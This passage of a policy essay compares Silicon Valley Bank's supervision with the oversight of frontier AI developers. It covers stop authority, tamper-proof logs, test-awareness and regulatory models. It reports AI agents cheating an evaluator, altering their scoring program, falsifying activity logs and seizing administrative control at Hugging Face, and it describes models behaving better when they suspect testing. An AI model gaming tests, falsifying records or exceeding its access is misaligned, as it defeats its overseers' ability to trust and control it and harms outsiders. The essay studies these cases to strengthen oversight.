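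Who keeps the records also matters. Banks settle Fedwire payments on the Federal Reserve's own books, so a bank in trouble cannot leave a payment out of the record. An AI developer keeps its own logs, sometimes on systems that its agents can reach. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that some of OpenAI's agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The developer should therefore copy its logs immediately to a place where neither the agents nor the team running the test can change them.

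Trade secrets are an obstacle, though a smaller one than for the full evidence behind a safety report. Even bare counts could show competitors when a developer had a new model and how heavily the developer was using it. The feed would also interest hackers, since it would list unfixed weaknesses. Sending it to one agency under strict secrecy, and publishing only totals, after a delay, would reduce both risks but not remove them.

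Finally, somebody has to understand what the records mean. In *Futurizing Bank Supervision*, Yesha Yadav, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, accepts that automated systems can collect and analyse far more than examiners can, but warns that they may miss context. She points to studies of financial markets, where exchanges that replaced floor traders with electronic trading lost some of the information that people had picked up from each other. A data feed and an embedded evaluator would therefore work better together than either would alone, because the evaluator could ask the team in person what an alarm was about.

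### Who can stop a system quickly

Spotting a problem in time is useful only if somebody can act on it. In March 2023 California's regulator had clear authority to close Silicon Valley Bank, and the FDIC had long experience taking over failed banks. The guarantee of uninsured deposits took longer, but the law already specified who had to approve it. Officials also had a weekend, when most payments stop.

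AI systems operate outside banking hours. The attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday, and the alert that led OpenAI to discover its role came on a Sunday eight days later. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. That is quick for a large organisation, but it is more than a third of the time the agents took to gain administrative control at Hugging Face.

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, which means that a stop would work, from institutional control, which means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to order it. They want each developer to name the person who can stop a system, say when that authority took effect, publish figures on its use, and show that somebody has used the stop or tested it under independent observation. Until then, they write, a stop authority is "a claim, not a fact".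 Silicon Valley Bank's access to the discount window was similarly untested.

Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall to a level fixed in advance, so nobody has to make the first decision in a panic. An AI developer could set similar automatic halts for events that are easy to recognise, such as an agent using a stolen password, and leave unusual cases to the person on call.

That person needs to know how certain to be before stopping anything. A simple rule is to stop when

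chance of serious harm > cost of a needless stop ÷ harm that a stop would prevent

Suppose, using invented figures, that pausing a test for a day costs $1 million and would prevent a break-in that does $50 million of damage. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 2 per cent, so waiting for proof would be a serious mistake. The threshold would be much higher for a product that hospitals or power companies depended on. But an internal test is usually cheap to pause and easy to restart, whereas a bank that suspends withdrawals for a day may never regain its customers' trust.

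### What to settle beforehand

Each developer should give at least one person on every shift the authority to stop any internal test or training run without asking permission. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with a Toyota production line, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the factory and nobody may punish them for it. That protection matters because most early stops will prove unnecessary. A different person, who has no deadline that depends on the result, should approve the restart; OpenAI's restart on 7 July came too soon.

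Developers and governments also need each other's contact details before an incident. OpenAI's email to Australia sat in a routine inbox for almost as long as American banks have to report an incident. Every frontier developer could keep a short list of people who answer the phone at night at the relevant agencies, its cloud providers and rival companies. Each agency would need a duty officer with authority to alert possible victims. Somebody should call the numbers every few months, because people change jobs.

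The list would not help if the victim were an organisation nobody had thought to include, as Hugging Face and Services Australia probably were. A national cybersecurity agency could act as the single point of contact and find the right person at the victim organisation.

Rehearsals would test all of this together. An outside evaluator could start a harmless imitation of a runaway agent without telling the team when, then time how long the staff take to notice it, decide to stop it and shut down the last copy. The exercise should also cover passwords the agents might have copied, any message board they could use to start again, and a call to the agency. A bank can test its emergency borrowing similarly, by moving a small bond to the discount window and borrowing overnight.

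## Where the comparison between banks and AI developers holds and where it fails

Any lesson that AI regulators take from Silicon Valley Bank depends on an argument from analogy, which infers from some likenesses between two things that they are probably alike in another way. Written out, the argument is:

1. Banks and AI developers can both change faster than the people who oversee them.
2. Both know more about their own risks than their overseers do.
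3. Both gain, at least for a while, from putting off the repair of a weakness.
4. Both can seriously harm people who had no say in the risk.
5. So what failed in bank supervision will fail in AI oversight, and what helps in banking will help with AI.

The last line claims that a banking failure is likely to recur in AI and that the same remedy will work there. The second claim needs more support. The failure is likely to recur if features shared by banks and AI developers caused it, but the remedy will work only if AI overseers also have whatever it relies on, such as a good measurement, trained staff or a legal power.

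### Testing the premises

In an Arabic newspaper column, *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»*, Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes calls the comparison apt because both industries change quickly and affect the whole economy. Banks can change quickly because they work with money. Tarullo points out that a manufacturer needs time to switch products, but a bank can soon redirect its funds to whatever lending looks most profitable.

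AI developers change faster than Silicon Valley Bank did, and in a different way. The bank grew enormously while taking much the same risk for a decade, so its supervisors mostly needed more people and to examine it sooner. A new AI model may do things that no earlier model could, and more examiners using the old tests would not be enough. The premise about speed therefore holds more strongly for AI than for banking, where most banks of that size grew slowly.

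The premise about knowledge is only partly true of AI. An outsider who reads a bank's accounts can see how much it has lent against property, but not how carefully it checked the borrowers. If it checked them carelessly, they may still make their payments for years, until a recession. An examiner with the bank's files can detect the careless lending much sooner.

AI developers also hold information that outsiders lack, such as unpublished test results and incident logs. But they have no equivalent of a bank's loan file for the model itself, because its behaviour comes from training and nobody wrote it down. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until July. Access to a developer's files can give an overseer the same information as the company, but both may still misunderstand the model.

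Banks have a particular reason to put off dealing with risk. Insured depositors have little reason to leave a risky bank, and the bank can expect emergency loans if it runs short of cash. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else bears part of the loss. AI developers have no deposit insurance, but competition can also lead them to put off dealing with risk. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. A company with commitments that large needs to sell new models to pay for them.

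Still, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in 2026, although doing so put them at some disadvantage. *Slippery slop*, an opinion piece by Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, adds that product liability and negligence law already apply to AI companies. The threat of a lawsuit gives them some reason to fix problems early, though most such suits begin only after somebody has been hurt. The premise about delay holds only as a tendency, as it did in banking.

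The evidence of harm is much stronger for banks than for AI developers. When a bank fails, its creditors may fail too, its forced sales can lower the value of other banks' assets, and depositors may pull their money from banks that merely resemble it. Tarullo cites considerable evidence that a full financial crisis permanently lowers an economy's growth path. The worst harms from AI have been forecast but have not happened. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests whether models do what their makers intend, put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. There is no historical record to check that estimate against. The break-ins of 2026 prove that AI developers can harm outsiders, but they do not show how severe that harm could be.

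These premises are sound enough to justify the warning from banking. Whether the remedies will work depends on seven differences.

### What officials can measure

Bank regulators use capital and liquidity as substitutes for a direct measure of the risk of failure, which they do not have, and they have agreed how to calculate both. These measures can mislead, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank, but banks and regulators know what they mean.

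AI has no agreed equivalent of the measures regulators use to judge a bank's risk. Evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* said their field lacks common standards and its tests often fail to predict how a system will behave in real use. Computing power is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A policy framework published in June (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers whose models take more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train, provided the company also earns or spends above set amounts. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may need less computing power in future.

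For now, regulators cannot write an AI version of the trigger tied to a bank's capital, but they can still supervise AI developers. The OCC began overseeing national banks in the 1860s, but the first binding capital regulation dates from 1985, so federal supervisors relied on rough guidelines and their own judgement for about 120 years. Deadlines for responding to findings are even easier to apply, because supervisors can tell whether a developer has responded even when nobody agrees how dangerous its model is.

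The lack of measures also creates the deeper problem of deciding how safe is safe enough. Tarullo argues that banking rules reflect a choice between more lending and fewer failures, and that supervisors should uphold this choice without quietly making the rules stricter. Where no rule exists, supervisors have to make the choice themselves. AI supervisors would have to do this on almost everything. Unless legislators gave them at least a rough standard, officials would decide how much risk the public should bear for faster progress.

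### Where supervisors get their leverage

A bank needs a charter, or licence, to operate and would struggle to attract ordinary depositors without federal insurance. It also needs approval for mergers and new branches. A low supervisory rating raises its insurance premiums and can require it to seek permission before changing its directors or senior managers. Because a bank will soon want something from its supervisors, they can apply pressure without going to court.

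An American AI developer needs no general licence to train or release a model, but the government can influence developers in other ways. It buys AI systems, and Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that legislatures attach safety conditions to that money. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model (Jeremy Kahn, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, 2026). The restriction helped prompt British officials to study what losing access to American models would cost their economy.

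The Fable 5 restriction shows that a determined government can find a way to act. But the government's position resembles that of the OCC in the 1860s, when the agency could close a bank and do little else. Supervisors can escalate effectively only if they have several steps available and can credibly threaten each one. An AI agency would need a licence requirement or a similar law to support those steps. Until such a law exists, deadlines for responding to findings can work mainly inside the companies, where a chief executive can already stop a training run.

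### What can be undone

The US government could protect Silicon Valley Bank's depositors over a weekend because they had lost money, which someone else could replace. Nobody can undo the theft of an AI model in this way. A thief who copies the files containing its "weights", the numbers set by training, has the model, can make more copies and can often retrain it to remove its safeguards. Anthropic therefore calls a model "not safe if it can be stolen or quietly copied", even if it would be safe to release.

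The contrast has exceptions. Developers can withdraw a model that runs only on their own computers, and no guarantee gives people back the years of work they lose in a recession. But insurance and emergency loans give bank supervisors some room for error. AI supervisors would have nothing similar after a model is stolen, which strengthens the case for acting on incomplete evidence.

Supervisors should inspect a developer's security long before a release. Their access also creates a risk, because a thief could use any outsider's access to steal an unreleased model. Anthropic's framework would require evaluators to protect their access in proportion to the danger.

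### What publicity does

Secrecy has a purpose in banking. If a supervisor announced that a bank was short of cash, depositors would withdraw their money and make the shortage worse. They might also run from healthy banks with similar customers. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a post on the blog A Plebe's Site that is hostile to bank-style supervision for AI, quotes two Wharton business school professors who want it. One of their reasons is that banks tell supervisors things they could never safely disclose to the public.

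An AI model does not become more dangerous because the public learns that it sometimes ignores instructions. The developer may lose customers, but that gives it a reason to fix the fault. Security flaws are the exception, since a published method for getting round a safeguard helps attackers immediately. Anthropic proposes letting developers remove such details, and trade secrets, from public documents if they state what kind of information they removed. An evaluator who has read the full version would comment publicly on whether the cuts were justified.

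Secrecy also encourages bank managers to speak more freely to examiners, and it would probably do the same for AI researchers. The blogger objects that the government cannot keep secrets, because Chinese hackers break in and officials leak. This risk is a good reason to limit how much an agency stores, but it applies equally to the bank files that agencies already hold.

AI supervisors could disclose that they have made a serious finding, its deadline and who must respond to it, while keeping interviews and technical details private. Such a notice about Silicon Valley Bank might have started the run, but for an AI developer it would let outsiders see a missed deadline while there was still time to complain.

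### Behaviour under test

A bank can borrow heavily for most of a quarter, repay some of the debt on the last day, report a healthy balance sheet and borrow again the next morning. This is called window dressing, and supervisors can detect it by asking for daily figures.

AI models can also look better when someone is checking them. In 2025, developers and outside researchers reported that some models, while working through a task, wrote that it was probably a test. In some experiments, models misbehaved less when they had written this. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in a 2026 statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where the models think they are unobserved. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the agents in OpenAI's July tests altered the program that scored them and falsified logs of their activity.

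Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR he thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current AI systems do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. If he is right, today's models are unlikely to be deceiving testers as part of a long-term plan. But even without such a plan, a test can mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test.

Bank managers who make their accounts look healthier for a reporting date know they are doing it, so a supervisor can question and punish them. A model's behaviour in tests may mislead its developer as much as the supervisor. A closer precedent is Volkswagen, which admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a model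 may learn in training to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

Running more tests helps less than it might seem. Suppose that each test has a 30 per cent chance of exposing a dangerous model, and that the results are independent. The chance that ten tests all miss it is

0.7<sup>10</sup> ≈ 2.8 per cent

Now suppose there is an even chance that the model can recognise this kind of test and will behave well in all ten. The chance of missing the danger becomes

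(0.5 × 100 per cent) + (0.5 × 2.8 per cent) ≈ 51 per cent

Another hundred tests of the same kind would bring it down only to 50 per cent.

Hughes wants developers to prove that their staff can override or shut down a system in emergencies they have not seen beforehand. He cites the Federal Reserve's annual stress tests, whose scenarios he says are secret, but the Federal Reserve announced in December 2024 that it would publish its scenarios for comment in advance, which weakens the precedent. Surprise is still a good way to test people, but it may not work on a model, which can detect signs that a situation is artificial even if it has never met that situation before. Supervisors should therefore also sample records of the model's ordinary work, much as the researchers measured Volkswagen's cars on the road.

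### Experience and staff

American states began supervising banks in the early 1800s, so today's examiners can learn from two centuries of mistakes. AI evaluation is far younger. The head of Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for outside checks on AI, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

Evaluators also know the companies' staff well. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with employees of those companies. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety consultant who has worked on nuclear power, thinks this is hard to avoid because people with the right expertise will probably have met one another. Anthropic suggests that a government agency rate evaluators and, in the most serious cases, assign the best ones at random, so that a developer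 cannot choose the most lenient.

AI regulators will find it easier to hire enough examiners than to find experienced ones. Studies of bank supervision suggest that staffing matters, and there are few frontier developers to cover. Six companies would need only 120 people if each had a team of 20, the number approved for Silicon Valley Bank. But even experienced examiners misread that bank's shortage of cash, and examiners new to AI will have less idea which unusual signs matter. At first they should rely more on events and deadlines listed in advance than on judgement. If they record what each warning led to, later examiners can learn from it.

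### Beyond the border

National authorities supervise banks but cooperate with each other. The Basel Committee brings together supervisors and central banks from 28 jurisdictions to agree on common standards. A foreign bank that wants to take deposits from the American public also needs American permission.

A national AI supervisor would have much less reach than a bank supervisor. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, argues that an AI agency would hold America back because China "will not adopt the same constraints". Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, replies that some Chinese rules, including those on identifying AI-generated content, are already stricter than American ones. Those rules show that China regulates AI, but labelling synthetic videos does not contain an agent that breaks into computers.

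Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are even harder to supervise. After the developer publishes the weights, Rosenbacke and colleagues observe, "there is no company for a supervisor to sit inside". They also recall that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites, so even bitter rivals can sometimes check each other. That precedent may help less with open models, because copies of a file are harder to count than missiles.

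Banking has a milder version of this problem, because strict rules can drive lending to firms that nobody supervises. Bank regulators accept that some lending will move and try to limit how much. AI regulators will probably have to do the same, but one unsupervised AI developer could do more damage than one unsupervised lender. The dated incidents of 2026 all came from American companies, so a national supervisor would still have had many incidents to deal with.

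### Is a system that failed at Silicon Valley Bank worth copying?

A Plebe's Site argues that the 2023 bank failures prove that stationing government experts inside companies does not work. The blogger thinks regulators missed the banks' elementary mistake of borrowing short-term and lending long-term. At Silicon Valley Bank, however, examiners recorded many of the weaknesses but did not act in time. Examiners who delay like this need a deadline for acting, rather than the better tools or training that would help those who miss a danger.

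More worryingly, Tarullo notes that supervisors' failings at the three American banks persisted under agency leaders appointed by both parties. Changing the leaders would therefore not be enough.

That argument counts strongly against copying bank supervision unchanged, but only weakly against learning from it. People can find and try to correct the faults of a system with a long record, while nobody would yet know the faults of a newly invented one. Hughes concedes that bank officials have sometimes seen risks without acting effectively, and wants AI supervisors who have the nerve to use their powers. It is hard to recruit people for their nerve, so a default that takes effect when officials do nothing seems more dependable.

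The objection keeps some of its force because of what can't be undone. Suppose, with invented figures, that supervisors have a 2 per cent chance each year of letting an irreversible disaster happen at any one developer. With six developers over ten years, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.98<sup>60</sup> ≈ 70 per cent

if the risks are independent. Cutting the yearly chance to 0.1 per cent would reduce the total to about 6 per cent. A system that usually works may be good enough for banks, which have insurance behind them. For AI, supervision has to be one safeguard among several.

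### Would aviation be a better model?

The main alternative to bank supervision as a model for regulating AI is testing before release, as with aircraft. In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He recommends regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A government agency or licensed private organisation would test powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block or reverse a release.

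Certification has a major advantage over bank supervision when regulators are slow. An airliner cannot carry passengers until the regulator approves it, so delay keeps it on the ground, whereas delay by bank supervisors let Silicon Valley Bank keep operating. But Anthropic's framework, published alongside the essay, might lose much of this advantage. As sketched, it would require an agency to find a violation, such as a missing evaluation or a significant remaining risk, before fining a developer or prohibiting further releases. One option would also require the agency to go to court first.

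The larger problem with a check before release is timing. It would have come too late for the attack on Hugging Face, the Medicare breach and Anthropic's break-ins, which all happened during training or testing. Its results could also go out of date quickly, because a model changes far more often than a certified aircraft design. In November 2026 guidance for examiners on banks' own use of AI, the OCC recognised that a check at a single point in time may be insufficient for systems whose behaviour changes, according to a law firm's summary, Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

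Evaluators have also had too little time to test thoroughly. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology knowledge, got four working days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, NPR reports. Under a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 are often necessary. A law could guarantee the time, but Sacks predicts long queues for approval at what he calls a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers. Kahn answers that restaurants and carmakers stay competitive despite regulation. That is true, but a two-month queue does more harm in an industry where rivals catch up within months.

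The Boeing 737 MAX was a failure of oversight comparable to Silicon Valley Bank. The FAA let Boeing do much of the checking of its own plane, and two crashes killed 346 people. Requiring approval before release protects the public only to the extent that whoever grants it is independent of the developer.

In practice the two models overlap. The FAA also oversees aircraft in service and can ground them. Anthropic's framework would require continuing duties as well as tests, including a risk report every six months that covers models used only inside the company. By September, after the summer's incidents, Amodei was also citing bank supervision as a precedent. Khan wants both mandatory testing and independent supervision.

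*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that supervision is the only form of regulation that would work for frontier AI. The incidents of 2026 support that view for training and internal use, which testing before release cannot cover. For release, a fixed requirement to pass independent tests seems better than leaving everything to a supervisor. Amodei adds that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear material that could be made into a weapon more than aircraft, and would then need stricter measures than either approach provides.

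### Which lessons survive

The table sets each lesson from banking against the difference that threatens it most.

| Lesson from banking | Hardest difference for it | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing a firm's files does not ensure that anyone acts | Leverage: AI evaluators have less power than bank supervisors | Yes, and more strongly |
| A serious finding needs a named person, a deadline and a default | Leverage: no American agency can impose one on a developer | Yes, though companies must start by binding themselves |
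| Overseers must look between scheduled examinations | Behaviour under test | Yes, if they sample ordinary work and the developer cannot alter the records |
| Emergency measures need rehearsal | Nobody can recall stolen weights | Partly: a shutdown can be rehearsed, but a rescue like the deposit guarantee is impossible |
| Supervisors need wide discretion | Experience and staff | Only as they gain experience |
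| A measured level of risk should trigger action | No agreed measures | Not yet |
| Findings should stay secret | Publicity does not cause a run on a model | Only for security flaws and private interviews |

The first three lessons hold for AI because they depend on how people behave when a warning is inconvenient, which is much the same in a bank and an AI company. Regulators can apply them with a modest staff and without measuring how dangerous a model is. The lessons' weak point is enforcement across borders, since no deadline can bind a foreign developer that ignores it. A default that pauses a model is also useless once strangers have copies, so every deadline for an open model has to expire before the developer publishes the weights.
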